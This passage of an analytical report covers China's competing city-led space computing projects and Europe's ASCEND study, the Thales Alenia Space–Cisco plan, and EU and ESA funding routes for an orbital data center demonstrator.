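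The industry ministry is involved in two committees. China Daily reported that the first began work at the same April conference, under an industry body that the ministry's think tank had initiated. It deals with standards, applications and links between satellites and the ground. The second, the Space Computing Working Committee, belongs to the China Computer Industry Association and first met on June 3 under the guidance of the ministry's electronics department. More than 100 organizations, with specialties ranging from radiation-hardened chips to launch services, had applied to join, according to SpaceNews' *China builds institutional framework for space computing push*.

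SpaceNews says the two mandates overlap and calls the arrangement typical of Chinese industrial policy. Committees like these can save companies a lot of trouble by agreeing on common interfaces, for example so that one company's satellite can send computing tasks to another's. They can't make companies build anything, and there is no sign that either committee has funding to distribute.

### Beijing's two centers

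Beijing has more than one space computing center, and the names are easy to confuse. At the April conference in southeast Beijing's Yizhuang development zone, organizers started preparing to set up a Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center to work on AI chips, energy and cooling, 周 (2026) reported for Xinhua. Two months later the city approved another center, led by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and several companies. Xinhua's *Beijing Approves Space Computing Industry Innovation Center* (2026) calls the second center the capital's first.

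The university-led center opened on June 29 in Haidian, a northwestern district that is home to many of Beijing's universities and technology companies. By then it too was called the Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center. Under its "company + alliance" structure, an operating company works with a wider group of members. The alliance started with 108 prospective members, including universities, state companies and private firms. A committee of 30 experts advises on technology.

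Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026) lists six research areas:

- chips designed for space
- computing payloads and the fast connections inside them
- satellite platforms and facilities for testing them on the ground
- AI models adapted to run on satellite hardware
- cloud software that covers both satellites and ground servers
- applications and trials with users

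The center has no constellation of its own to build. The more concrete results at its opening were a test version of a platform for booking satellites, payloads and ground stations, and two new ground stations for Tiansuan, a research constellation. These are cheap and useful, especially for a company that wants to try a chip or a program in orbit without buying a satellite.

The announcement of the center's opening doesn't mention the city's June call for project proposals, and the amount of funding for that call is unknown.

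Yizhuang is meanwhile continuing with its own center. On June 3, hours before the news about Haidian, it held a closed meeting about the center with the display maker BOE, the rocket company LandSpace and others, according to *Beijing Yizhuang convenes space-computing symposium with BOE, Galaxy Space, LandSpace and others* (2026), from the small specialist site cislunarspace.cn. Yizhuang had just registered a research institute that also plans a "company + alliance" structure, according to the same site's *Beijing Space Intelligence Computing Research Institute Registered in Beijing Yizhuang* (2026). Including the Astro-future Institute, which controls Orbital Chenguang, Beijing has at least three organizations trying to bring the same industry together.

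### Xingshu has been unveiled but not launched

Shanghai presented the Xingshu Plan, also translated as Star Pivot, at the World AI Conference on July 18. Fudan University and a company called Xingshu Tiansuan lead it. The plan has three phases:

| Phase | Computing satellites | Smaller edge-computing satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 2 | 12 |
| Commercial deployment | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial operation | About 1,000 in total | |

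None of the phases has a public date. The project starts with a group of three satellites: one with a large computer, a weather satellite and an imaging satellite in a very low orbit. The weather and imaging satellites would send their data by laser to the computing satellite, which would analyze it and send only the results to Earth. The operators also want to eventually rent computing time to energy companies, shipping firms, banks and government departments.

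English-language reports give different impressions of whether these satellites are in orbit. *Shanghai's 'Xingshu Plan' adopts perovskite tandem solar cells* (Perovskite-Info) describes them as "launched together" and says the verification phase will "add" more, which suggests that the first three are already in orbit. *Shanghai showcases satellites of its space-based computing network for AI* (朱, 2026, China Daily) describes Shanghai as "unveiling" its first satellites and puts the launches in the future.

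Shanghai announced the first constellation of its Xingshu plan in 2026 but did not launch it then. The headline of 第一财经's *WAIC重磅｜上海“星枢计划”首发星座正式发布* (2026) uses *fabu* (发布), to announce or release, where a report of a rocket launch would use *fashe* (发射). NewSpace Index listed no Xingshu satellites in orbit at the end of July, and no launch has been reported since.

A shared name may have added to the confusion. Six days after the unveiling, the rocket that carried Chenguang-1 also launched a satellite nicknamed Fuxi, the name of Xingshu's weather satellite. OutRocket's *Chenguang-1* identifies the Fuxi in orbit as Xiguang-2 03, an Earth-observation satellite, and lists nothing from Xingshu on that flight.

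The main Xingshu satellite would be powerful by Chinese standards. Its designers promise 32 petaflops, 15 kilowatts of solar power, liquid cooling and laser links of 400 gigabits per second. They don't give the number format, but at 8-bit precision, 32 petaflops is about what sixteen Nvidia H100s can do. Those would draw about 11 kilowatts, so the computing and power figures are at least consistent. Even if all 1,000 satellites had 15 kilowatts each, which isn't the plan, the constellation would have 15 megawatts, or 1.5% of a gigawatt.

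Perovskite-Info also reports that Drinda, the parent of a solar cell manufacturer, controls the operating company through a subsidiary with a 74% stake. The main satellite will use a new type of solar cell based on perovskite, which is cheaper than the gallium arsenide in most satellite panels. Xingshu is therefore partly a showcase for Drinda's main product, and could be worthwhile for the company even if no one rents its computing capacity.

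Shanghai has its own economic interest in Xingshu. 第一财经 reports a forecast that Xingshu will bring in more than a hundred suppliers within five years and help push the annual output of the city's space computing industry past 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion), more than 140 times ADA Space's 2025 revenue.

### Pearl is already in orbit, on another company's satellites

Shanghai's second project, the Pearl Constellation, followed on September 13. Its operator, Orient Space Computing, wants to build a gigawatt-class constellation and has signed up 27 partners, including Alibaba Cloud, the solar manufacturers Jinko and Trina, and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX.

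Orient hasn't said how many satellites it plans. At 15 kilowatts each, like Xingshu's main satellite, a gigawatt would take about 67,000. The schedule is also vague. The company will launch test satellites, then a first operational batch, and "gradually" build a global network by 2030, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Unveils New GW-Class Space-Based Computing Network Project* (2026). It hopes to earn money by leasing computing power, charging for each token (a short piece of text) that an AI model processes, and building orbital data centers to order.

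Orient's tests in orbit began in October, a month after its chief executive, Liu Jingjing, told Yicai they would start in 2027. On October 14 Pearl's pilot satellite reached orbit, and six satellites on the same rocket carried Orient's computers, each with about 2 petaflops and 16 terabytes of storage, according to a company text in 上海科技's *太空计算“明珠星座”计划启航，上海东方天算6台太空计算载荷首发入轨* (2026).

The rocket carried ADA Space's second Star-Compute group, and Pearl's satellites are the same satellites. Pearl's pilot is numbered Xingshidai-44 in ADA Space's series. Adding Pearl's satellites to ADA Space's would count them twice, so China's total remains about 26 computing satellites.

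Orient's figures also cast some doubt on the group's computing power. The estimate of 80 POPS assumes that all eight satellites carry ADA Space's new payload. If Orient's computers replaced it on six, the total would be nearer 32 POPS, assuming the same number format. The satellites may well carry both, but neither company has published a full list.

In a September interview with Yicai (第一财经), Liu said that data centers on the ground in China can still meet the needs of AI, while the United States is in a hurry because it is short of power. Shanghai's motives for Pearl are therefore mostly strategic.

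This contradicts Yu's first argument for the national study, that computing on the ground is reaching its limits. Liu is probably more credible here, because a company selling computers in orbit has an incentive to say that the ground is full. If Liu is right, China has no urgent need for large orbital data centers and can spend several years on tests. Demand alone also wouldn't pay for Pearl, so somebody would have to value the strategic position enough to cover the losses.

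### Nebula and its 1.5 billion yuan

Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, announced the Nebula Constellation Plan on November 9. The idea came from the Aerospace Information Research Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Users would ask for a result, such as an analysis of a flooded area, and the network would choose the satellites and computers to produce it. Wu Yirong, the institute's academic director, said, "Users don't need to know where the satellite is," according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils New Space Computing Network Project in Hefei* (2026).

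Nebula has no published satellite count and no dated phases. Its operating company, Nebula Space Intelligence, has registered capital of 1.5 billion yuan ($223 million). The company's owners include an investment arm of the academy, central and local state companies, and six industrial partners that together cover chips, servers, cooling, satellite control, construction and data services.

The owners can usually pay in the 1.5 billion yuan over several years, but they are legally bound to pay it, which makes it a firmer commitment than a bank's credit line. It is 150 times the registered capital of Orbital Chenguang. At the average price ADA Space charges, it would buy about 49 satellites, not including launches or ground stations.

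The plan began with two of the six partners, the data company Geovis and the server maker Sugon, rather than with the city or the Five-Year Plan. In July 2025 the two companies agreed to develop space computing together. Geovis's president told China Securities Journal at the time that they would discuss a constellation, and called it a way to secure a strategic position in the future space industry. Hefei and the academy seem to have provided most of what the companies lacked, including a base and public money.

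### Chinese chips in orbit

Nebula and Pearl both aim to use only Chinese technology. Hygon, which makes server processors and AI chips, will supply Nebula. Biren, a Shanghai designer of AI chips, is a partner in Pearl. The US government put Hygon on its export blacklist in 2019 and Biren in 2023. A constellation that depended on Nvidia would be exposed to the next change in American rules. Xingshu also plans to use a Chinese processor made for space.

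If a domestic chip needs more power than a foreign one for the same work, a satellite using it needs bigger solar panels and radiators, which add to the weight a rocket has to lift. In a data center on the ground, the extra power raises the electricity bill. None of the three projects has published its chips' computing power per watt.

Radiation is the other worry. The announcements of Nebula and Pearl include no radiation test of a Hygon or Biren chip like the one Google published for its own chip. Tests in orbit have started elsewhere. *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing* (Hu and Song, 2026) reports that Jitianxing A-04, a satellite from Zhejiang Lab and its partners, launched in July partly to test how well Chinese graphics processors work in space. The ministry has also promised to support research on radiation-resistant chips, according to *Nation to advance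 space computing industry amid global race for tech edge* (Ma, 2026).

Hu Haiying directs the academy's microsatellite institute, another Pearl partner. At the forum where Orient presented Pearl, Hu said that engineers haven't yet settled on a common technical approach. In Hu's view, keeping a chip designed for the ground working for years in orbit requires adapting the circuits, the whole computer and the algorithms, as well as protecting the chip.

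Dong Chaofeng, who manages Biren's software ecosystem and customer solutions, thinks the specifications of individual chips matter less than how the parts of the system work together. Hardening every component against radiation is expensive and slows development, so error-tolerant software should provide some of the protection. Dong has an obvious interest in saying that chips aren't the bottleneck, although Google's results also suggest they aren't.

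Dong also said that most computers now in orbit are single machines with a single processor card, and that full clusters are two to three years away. They would therefore arrive in late 2028 at the earliest, and more likely in 2029, leaving Pearl about a year to expand a first cluster into a global network by 2030. As a supplier, Dong would profit from a rush, but sees no point in trying to run a trillion-parameter AI model in space within three years and advises the industry to wait for reusable rockets, laser links and better power systems.

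### A national program or a race between cities?

ESPI describes a system in which the state sets policy for companies and cities to carry out. HFW similarly describes a "centralised, fully integrated ecosystem" with CASC at its head. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade (CCPIT), a state body, refers to "coordinated regional moves" in the sector.

Some of the same people and institutes are involved in several of these programs. Wang Jianyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chairs the Space Computing Working Committee and is also one of Xingshu's four chief scientists. Two of Pearl's partners, which make satellites and space power systems, belong to CASC's Shanghai branch, and Pearl's computers fly on ADA Space's satellites. Cities are also far more likely to back a sector that the national government has named in a five-year plan.

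But it's hard to find any division of labor among these programs, which suggests they weren't planned as one national network. Beijing has two centers with the same name. Shanghai announced two constellations within two months, with different universities, operators and suppliers, and both are meant to rent out computing power. Xingshu and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou each want about 1,000 satellites, Zhejiang Lab by 2032. China Mobile plans 2,520, according to a June headline from 每经网, a business news site.

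The order of events also counts against the top-down account. The first Three-Body launch, Beijing's plan for orbital data centers, and the agreement between Geovis and Sugon all came before the national measures of 2026. Shanghai presented its first constellation while the defense administration was still studying whether to build a national one. In these cases national policy mostly followed local projects, though it may have helped later ones such as Nebula find investors.

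Competition between cities can be national policy. The Five-Year Plan endorses "race-track" selection, in which several teams work on the same problem and the state backs whichever does best. China's electric car industry developed in much the same way, with local governments supporting rival manufacturers. This method can produce strong competitors quickly, though it wastes money on those that fail.

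Beijing is also aware of the waste. The draft plan, in NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026), warns against building infrastructure too far ahead of demand and promises a list of things local governments may not do to attract investment. In its draft listing document, ADA Space expects future space policy to include removing duplicate construction among its aims. In September four regions proposed a joint industrial corridor for space computing, 第一财经 reported, so some local governments apparently prefer cooperating to waiting for orders.

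China has a national direction and competing city projects, but it doesn't yet have a national program run by one organization with a budget, a design and a deadline. The feasibility study could lead to one. If the administration approves and funds a constellation, CASC would be an obvious choice to lead the work, and some of the city projects would probably become suppliers or shut down.

Even with central backing, China's orbital computing projects might not move quickly. The country's two state-led internet constellations, Guowang and Qianfan, have far more official support than any computing project and are planned to total 27,992 satellites. Both are behind schedule, largely because China still lacks the reusable rockets needed to launch satellites cheaply and often, according to *Orbital geopolitics*, a study by MERICS, a German think tank on China.

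## ASCEND and the Thales Alenia Space–Cisco plan

Europe's most developed design for a data center in orbit comes from Thales Alenia Space, a satellite manufacturer owned by Thales of France and Leonardo of Italy. The company led ASCEND, an EU-funded feasibility study that finished in April 2024. On December 2, 2026, it announced a second project with the American network equipment maker Cisco. Neither project is known to have led to a satellite order.

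### What ASCEND designed

ASCEND, short for Advanced Space Cloud for European Net zero emission and Data sovereignty, is named for the project's two justifications. The study took 16 months and cost about €2 million, NBC Washington reported. That is about half the average price ADA Space charges for a satellite.

*Reducing environmental and energy costs Space-based data centres*, from the German aerospace center DLR, lists nine partners. Carbone 4, a French consultancy, and VITO, a Belgian research institute, worked on the environmental comparison. Orange, CloudFerro and the Belgian arm of Hewlett Packard Enterprise covered cloud computing, and ArianeGroup covered rockets. Airbus, DLR and Thales Alenia Space worked on the spacecraft.

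The team designed a modular system. A first version with 13 building blocks would supply 10 megawatts, enough to start selling cloud services, and 1,300 blocks would supply one gigawatt by 2050. Each block would provide about 770 kilowatts and have a surface area of 6,300 square meters. That size is realistic, since by Turyshev's estimates 770 kilowatts of computing needs about 4,300 square meters of solar panels and 1,900 of radiating surface.

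Thales Alenia Space's *ASCEND*, an interview with study manager Damien Dumestier from before the study's results, put the solar panels needed for 10 megawatts at about 35,000 square meters. That is more optimistic than Turyshev's ratio, which gives 56,000 square meters.

The blocks would fly in a sun-synchronous orbit 1,400 kilometers up, according to InCyber's *Will orbital data centers soon be a reality*. A dawn-dusk orbit becomes free of eclipses at roughly that altitude, and Dumestier says the altitude has relatively little debris.

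At 1,400 kilometers there is also almost no air to slow a data center down, so it would need little fuel to stay in orbit. This answers an objection from Michael Winterson, managing director of the European Data Centre Association, who estimated that even a 1-megawatt center in low orbit would need 280 tonnes of fuel a year to stay up. The International Space Station, which orbits less than a third as high, uses several tonnes a year.

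Robots would assemble and maintain the data centers. In Intelligent Data Centres' *Beyond Earth*, Yves Durand, the company's technology director, calls this the only major innovation compared with the space station. The blocks would stack inside a rocket, robots would join them in orbit, and the rocket would bring old servers back to Earth for repair or recycling. The robotics would build on EROSS IOD, a European demonstrator that was due to fly its first mission in 2026.

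### A rocket that doesn't exist

Dumestier says in Orange's *Lower emissions and reinforced digital sovereignty* that ground data centers produce about 80% of their CO2 emissions in operation. Solar power in orbit would eliminate most of those emissions, but building and launching the hardware would add others. Thales Alenia Space (2024) reported that putting data centers in orbit would cut emissions significantly only with a launcher that emits a tenth as much over its life cycle.

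The launcher would have to lift 35 tonnes to 1,400 kilometers and fly up to 50 times. ASCEND concluded from work by ArianeGroup and an earlier study for ESA that such a rocket was feasible. Dumestier wanted the first one ready by 2035. Latvia Space's *Space data centres* gives a more cautious account, reporting Dumestier as saying that a cleaner launcher wasn't feasible "tomorrow" but might be in a few years.

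Europe would also need to launch the rocket very often, because each block takes a whole flight. The full system would need 1,300 flights in 15 years, or about 87 a year. The whole world made around 300 launches in 2025, according to *What if AI data centres were put in space?* (Vale, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. If each rocket flew 50 times, 26 could deliver all the blocks, but replacing worn-out servers would take many more flights.

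Figures from Dumestier's earlier interview give a rough estimate of the potential carbon savings. He said Europe's data centers would emit 20 million tonnes of CO2 a year until 2030, and that ASCEND would replace a tenth of their energy use by supplying 10 terawatt-hours. That implies about 200 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. One gigawatt of data center capacity running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, so moving it into orbit would avoid at most about 1.4 million tonnes of operating emissions a year, before subtracting the emissions from rockets and satellites.

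The emissions saving would shrink as Europe's electricity became cleaner. ASCEND would reach one gigawatt in 2050, the same year the EU aims to reach net zero. If the EU succeeds, data centers on the ground will produce few operating emissions for orbital ones to avoid.

Durand partly answers this by arguing that clean electricity may be scarce, and that data centers with their own power in orbit would leave more of it for everyone else. The argument is reasonable, but new wind or nuclear plants could also make more clean electricity available.

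Vale warns that lifetime emissions could be higher in orbit than on the ground. This is consistent with ASCEND, whose positive result assumes the cleaner rocket. Vale adds that scientists still poorly understand how large numbers of satellites burning up on re-entry would pollute the upper atmosphere.

Thales Alenia Space's forecast of a return of several billion euros by 2050 also depends on a cheap, reusable heavy rocket. *Advanced Space Cloud for European Net zero emissions and Data sovereignty*, the project's own summary on CORDIS, is more cautious than the press release. It calls the results encouraging but says they "need to be consolidated in further studies".

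### Data sovereignty depends on the operator

The second justification for ASCEND is that it would give Europeans more control over their data. Dumestier says that European companies with data centers in space wouldn't have to comply with laws such as the US CLOUD Act, which can require cloud providers to give their customers' data to American authorities.

But that law applies to companies under American jurisdiction wherever they keep the data. An American provider could receive an order for data in Frankfurt or in orbit, while a European provider outside American jurisdiction would be as safe from such orders in Frankfurt as in orbit. ESPI's 2025 report similarly says that security depends on who controls the infrastructure as well as where the data is.

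Putting the servers in orbit would also create legal problems. Vale notes that the 1960s Outer Space Treaty covers jurisdiction over space objects but has no explicit rules on data. Some companies and experts want regulators to consider a "digital flag state", by analogy with ships. The EU might also have to clarify how its privacy law, the GDPR, applies to personal data sent from Europe to a satellite.

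ASCEND's better argument is about capacity. Dumestier says that most of the data centers Europeans use are outside Europe, and that moving this computing to Europe would require more electricity and stronger grids. Orbital data centers could do some of the computing instead, if Europeans operated them.

### What followed the study

Thales Alenia Space proposed to build up to a gigawatt in three steps:

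| Step | Computing power | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 50 kW | 2031 |
| First commercial data center | 10 MW | 2035 or 2036 |
| Full system | 1 GW | 2050 |

The date for the demonstrator is Dumestier's target for a proof of concept, which is presumably the same project. Durand wanted to launch the demonstrator "rapidly" on existing rockets. Vale says ASCEND aims for an operational system from 2030, at least five years earlier than the dates Dumestier and Durand give.

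The company also wanted follow-up studies in 2024 and 2025, and was discussing them with European agencies. Two years after the study ended, the European Commission was still asking whether orbital data centers could be economically and environmentally sound. Zuzana Mazanova, who heads its unit for the single market in space, raised the question at the Commission's May 2026 workshop in Brussels. Speakers thought full deployment was at least decades away, EU Space reported, and the workshop concluded that small demonstrators in orbit should be the immediate priority.

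### The agreement with Cisco

Seven months later, Thales Alenia Space and Cisco announced that their space computing infrastructure would be in full operation by the early 2030s. That sounds much more ambitious than the view in Brussels, but the companies haven't said how large it will be. A few satellites serving a few customers could count as full operation and still be decades away from a gigawatt of capacity.

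Thales Alenia Space would contribute its experience in designing and building spacecraft, and Cisco its experience with networks and security, according to Evertiq's *Cisco, Thales Alenia Space to design Europe’s orbital computing infrastructure* (2026). The companies want to connect the satellites to the networks customers already use on the ground. The plan covers orbital data centers, AI processing in orbit and the kind of onboard processing European satellites already do.

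NeoTeo's *Cisco and Thales Alenia Space plan orbital computing* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Thales Alenia Space aims to have a first computing capability in orbit by 2030, the only known intermediate step. The company plans to use solar power and is talking to cloud providers, satellite operators and defense ministries as potential customers.

The companies haven't announced a budget, a number of satellites, an orbit, a rocket or a customer. They list power, heating and cooling, radiation and backup systems as the main engineering problems, but NeoTeo notes that they gave no detailed solutions. They promise data center services "for any use case across any industry", which is hard to reconcile with the limits on laser links and ground stations.

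Thales Alenia Space may also have different owners by the time it launches any orbital data center hardware. In October 2025, Thales, Leonardo and Airbus signed a memorandum to combine their space businesses in a new company, which could begin operating in 2027 if regulators approve (Airbus, 2025). The new company would inherit the Cisco agreement and have to decide how much of its own money to invest in it. It would also bring together two of ASCEND's industrial partners.

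### What an American partner means for independence

Cisco's involvement is hard to reconcile with the case for European independence. ASCEND was supposed to help European customers escape American law, and one aim of the proposed merger with Airbus is Europe's "strategic autonomy". In the announcement, neither company explains how an American partner fits with these goals. Delphine Knab, who leads strategy at Thales Alenia Space, describes the collaboration as a step toward "a resilient European Space Computing ecosystem". Cisco's Guru Shenoy talks about extending a secure AI network "beyond Earth" and doesn't mention independence.

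How much this matters depends on Cisco's role. If it only supplies equipment and software, customers' data could stay entirely with a European operator, and the CLOUD Act would be a small concern because Cisco would have nothing to hand over. If Cisco ran the network or held the encryption keys, American authorities could order it to provide whatever data it controlled, which is the situation ASCEND promised to avoid.

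A second risk, even if Cisco never sees any data, is that the United States could restrict exports of Cisco's equipment or of the software updates that keep it secure. It is much less likely to do this to Europe than to China, but advocates of European independence worry about precisely this kind of unlikely event. According to NeoTeo, the links between orbit and ground would handle customers' traffic as well as the telemetry and control that operators use to monitor and command their satellites. A problem with the equipment for these links could therefore affect the whole system.

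Thales Alenia Space has worked with American companies on space computing before. Hewlett Packard Enterprise took part in ASCEND through its Belgian subsidiary. Thales Alenia Space also planned to test a powerful computer on the space station in 2023 as part of a partnership with Microsoft, according to an earlier announcement carried by SpaceNews. An all-European system would probably take longer and cost more, and it might still need foreign chips.

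A European operator could reduce the risk by keeping the encryption keys, running the satellites itself and ensuring it could replace Cisco's equipment on the ground. Defense ministries will presumably insist on similar safeguards before they sign. The companies haven't said who will operate the system, so it's too early to call it independent, even with a European name on the satellites.

### European computers already in orbit

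The smaller European projects have flown much more than ASCEND. The best known is Φ-sat-2, a satellite that processes data onboard, which ESA launched in August 2024. According to ESPI, the Φ-sat missions can discard cloudy pictures and spot events such as wildfires.

ION SCV-004, an Italian spacecraft that D-Orbit launched in January 2022, came closer to a cloud service. It carried an iX5-100 computer from the Swedish company Unibap. ESA invited outside developers to propose programs for the computer and chose some to run in orbit. According to ESA, users could work with images from the spacecraft's own sensors, images stored on board from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, or their own data.

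That was two years before ADA Space launched the oldest of the roughly 26 satellites in China's count, so European companies were early to let outside users run software on a satellite. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because D-Orbit built the spacecraft mainly to carry small satellites to their orbits, and its computer was tiny by 2026 standards.

European suppliers are still sending up new hardware. On March 31, 2026, the Belgian startup EDGX launched its first product, an AI computer called STERNA. It flew aboard another organization's small satellite on a SpaceX rocket. ESA's *Off-the-shelf AI-powered data processing unit successfully launches aboard 16U satellite* (2026) describes the mission as a series of experiments in orbit.

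Other companies are at earlier stages or make parts of the system. The Polish firm KP Labs worked with IBM's European research arm on ESA's *Space-Based Data Centres* (2024), which starts from the shortage of download capacity. ESPI also names Edge Aerospace and Loft Orbital among the European companies in the field. The French startup ALATYR plans to do computing in orbit but isn't known to have launched anything.

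ESPI counted only about €70 million of private investment in space data centers between 2020 and late 2025, across nearly 30 companies in Europe, North America and Asia. ADA Space's reported funding round in April 2026 was worth roughly €450 million, more than six times that total.

### The missing order

Thales Alenia Space has plenty of experience with funded programs. On November 23, nine days before announcing the Cisco agreement, it won a contract worth more than €240 million for Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation program, according to ABC Bourse's *Thales Alenia Space et Cisco s'allient pour le traitement de données* (2026). Under such a contract, the customer has decided what it wants and committed money, and the manufacturer has to deliver.

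ADA Space has a production line and 114 computing satellites on order to keep it running, while the Thales Alenia Space–Cisco plan has potential customers and a target date.

Europe has done the feasibility study, and its companies have flown small computers. The missing step is a paid order for a demonstrator, a satellite powerful enough to test whether the power, cooling and links of an orbital data center work together. The demonstrator wouldn't have to wait for the clean rocket. Turyshev's ratios imply that the 50-kilowatt version Durand proposed would need about 280 square meters of solar panels, and that its panels and radiators would weigh about 1.5 tonnes, which existing launchers could easily carry. It would have more than eight times the power of Chenguang-1 and could run about 70 Nvidia H100s.

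ESA, the EU or a group of defense ministries could place the order, possibly with money from the EU's next budget. A new type of satellite usually takes at least three years to build and test, so Thales Alenia Space would need a contract by about the end of 2027 to have its first computing capability in orbit by 2030.

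## The European program proposed for the 2028–2034 budget

ESPI has twice advised Europe on orbital data centers, in November 2025 and August 2026. Its most ambitious proposal is a "moonshot" project in the EU's next seven-year budget, which starts in 2028. EU leaders failed to agree on that budget in late November 2026. Even if they agree by the end of the year, the EU probably won't sign its first research grants under the new budget until about the end of 2028.

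### What ESPI recommended

In its 2025 report, ESPI tied each recommendation to a funding source. Europe would first test components and operating methods through ESA's General Support Technology Programme (GSTP), which pays companies to develop new space hardware, and the European Commission's in-orbit demonstration and validation program, which launches new technology into space. ESPI saw near-term opportunities in better onboard processing and in connecting satellites to cloud services on the ground.

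The moonshot would build on Thales Alenia Space's ASCEND study and go beyond research and demonstration. ESPI wanted a phased roadmap to commercial deployment, with support from ARTES, ESA's satellite communications program.

In the August 2026 brief that Lahiri covered, ESPI recommended political guidance, investment support, regulation and international working groups. In November it had said what Europe should build and which programs could pay for it. By August it was focusing on conditions that would encourage companies to build. The two lists are compatible, but the second looks a lot like ESPI's own description of China, where the state sets a direction and supports working groups while companies do the work.

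China's experience is a better argument for the first list. ADA Space had twelve satellites in orbit before the national plans and committees of 2026 existed. Political guidance is still worthwhile because it costs little, can start before 2028, and may help a project find sponsors in the budget talks. However, satellites will be built only if someone also orders them.

### What a moonshot is

Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, mainly funds research and early demonstrations, and companies have to find other money for later stages. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2025) presents moonshots as a way to close that gap. Each would use pooled funding from the EU, national governments and private investors to go from research through demonstration to real-world use.

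The Commission lists eleven areas, including fusion energy, clean aviation and a new particle collider at CERN. Neither this list nor the one in the European Parliament's *Horizon Europe framework programme for research and innovation 2028–2034* mentions orbital data centers by name, though they could fit under data sovereignty, next-generation AI or the space economy. Other official publications mention them, such as the 2026 briefing for the Parliament and the EU's account of its Brussels workshop, but neither of these two commits any money.

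Even the listed projects have no guaranteed funding. The proposed law doesn't define moonshots, according to the European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an EU advisory body. Horizon Europe could fund a project's research, the new European Competitiveness Fund could fund its deployment, and national allocations could fund other parts. An orbital data center would therefore probably need approval under two EU funds, as well as money from governments and companies. It would also compete with expensive projects such as the collider, which CERN estimates would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs.

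It isn't settled who would set the priorities, either. The member states' negotiating position would give governments a more prominent role, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reports that the Parliament's industry and research committee wants advice from a council of at least 30 independent experts. The choice could matter a great deal for orbital data centers, because governments with large satellite manufacturers have an industrial reason to support them, while independent experts might be harder to convince that the data centers deserve money ahead of fusion or quantum computing.

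### How the EU agrees on its budget

The Commission proposes the seven-year budget, formally the Multiannual Financial Framework. All 27 governments must then agree to it, and the Parliament must consent. In practice, national leaders settle the total and its main divisions at a summit. The Parliament and the governments must also pass a separate law for each program, including Horizon Europe.

The Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion in July 2025. On November 21, 2026, European Council President António Costa suggested reducing it to about €1.78 trillion. His proposal would cut the Commission's allocation for "competitiveness, prosperity and security" by about 16%, according to *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026).

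The leaders met on November 26 and ended talks early the next morning without a deal. Germany, the Netherlands and five other countries wanted a smaller budget, while a group of 17, including Italy, Poland and Spain, wanted to protect farm subsidies and regional funding. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz also made Germany's support conditional on all 27 countries helping to finance a loan to Ukraine. The dispute is unrelated to space but could delay money for European space projects.

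The Parliament's lead negotiators, by contrast, rejected Costa's total as too low, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). They calculated it at 0.97% of the EU's gross national income, excluding the cost of repaying pandemic debt, compared with the 1.11% agreed in 2020 for the current budget.

Leaders will try again on December 17 and 18. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports serious doubt that they will reach a deal by the end of the year. France holds its presidential election in April and May 2027, and President Emmanuel Macron has said that without a deal by year-end, the talks would pass to his successor in the second half of 2027.

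That would be late, but it has happened before. Leaders agreed on the current budget in July 2020, less than six months before it began, and the law for Horizon Europe followed in April 2021, nearly four months after the program was supposed to start. If they miss the deadline, the EU treaty extends the previous year's spending limits, but not the current Horizon Europe law, which covers only 2021 to 2027.

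### Horizon Europe will probably grow

Research funding has done fairly well in the budget talks so far. The Commission proposed €175 billion for Horizon Europe, and the Parliament's committee wants €200 billion. An early proposal from Cyprus, which chaired the governments' talks in the first half of 2026, cut the Commission's figure to €167.9 billion, according to Science|Business' *Partial agreement on the next Horizon Europe sets Council on collision course*.

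Costa's plan would raise the program's budget by 57%, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). The current budget is roughly €95 billion, so the next would be about €150 billion. If the 57% is on top of inflation, the total would be close to the Commission's €175 billion.

Any of these budgets could easily pay for a demonstrator. One that cost €240 million, the value of the Copernicus contract Thales Alenia Space won in November, would use less than 0.2% of €150 billion. A commercial data center would cost far more, and research grants aren't designed to cover that.

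### ESA could pay sooner

ESA is separate from the EU and has its own members, including Britain, Norway and Switzerland. All members pay for its science program in proportion to the size of their economies. Most other programs, including GSTP and ARTES, are optional, and each government chooses which to join and how much to contribute.

ESA then awards each country's companies contracts worth roughly what their government paid in. This makes it easier to raise money, since ministers know most of it will come back to their own industry, but it also limits which countries will pay. A demonstrator built largely in Thales Alenia Space's French and Italian factories would need most of its money from France and Italy, unless the company gave a good share of the work to suppliers in other countries.

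Ministers decide on contributions about every three years. They last met on November 26 and 27, 2025, in Bremen, and pledged a record €22.1 billion. ESPI published its report that month, much too late to get a large new program onto the agenda. The next meeting is due in 2028.

GSTP and ARTES already have funding and can award contracts between those meetings. GSTP suits radiators, power systems and processors. ARTES is a natural fit for laser links but a less obvious one for servers, and companies usually have to pay part of the cost of its projects.

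The table shows roughly when each route could produce a first contract:

| Route | What has to happen first | Earliest likely contract |
|---|---|---|
| GSTP or ARTES, with money already pledged | Support from the governments whose companies would do the work | 2027 |
| New optional ESA program | Ministers' meeting in 2028 | 2029 |
| Horizon Europe, if leaders agree in December 2026 | Program law in 2027, first calls for proposals in January 2028 | End of 2028 |
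| Horizon Europe, if leaders agree in late 2027 | Program law by early or mid-2028 | 2029 |

In EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026), university groups ask for a January 2028 start. Applicants typically get a few months to write proposals, and the Commission allows itself eight months after the deadline to evaluate them and sign grants. A first grant by the end of 2028 is therefore optimistic, and it might pay only for a design.

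A demonstrator that took three years to build would then launch in about 2032 at the earliest. Of the routes in the table, only ESA's existing programs could produce a contract by the end of 2027, in time for Thales Alenia Space's 2030 target. The alternatives are funding from a national government, a defense ministry or the company itself. The next EU budget comes too late for the first satellite but could pay for a second, larger one.

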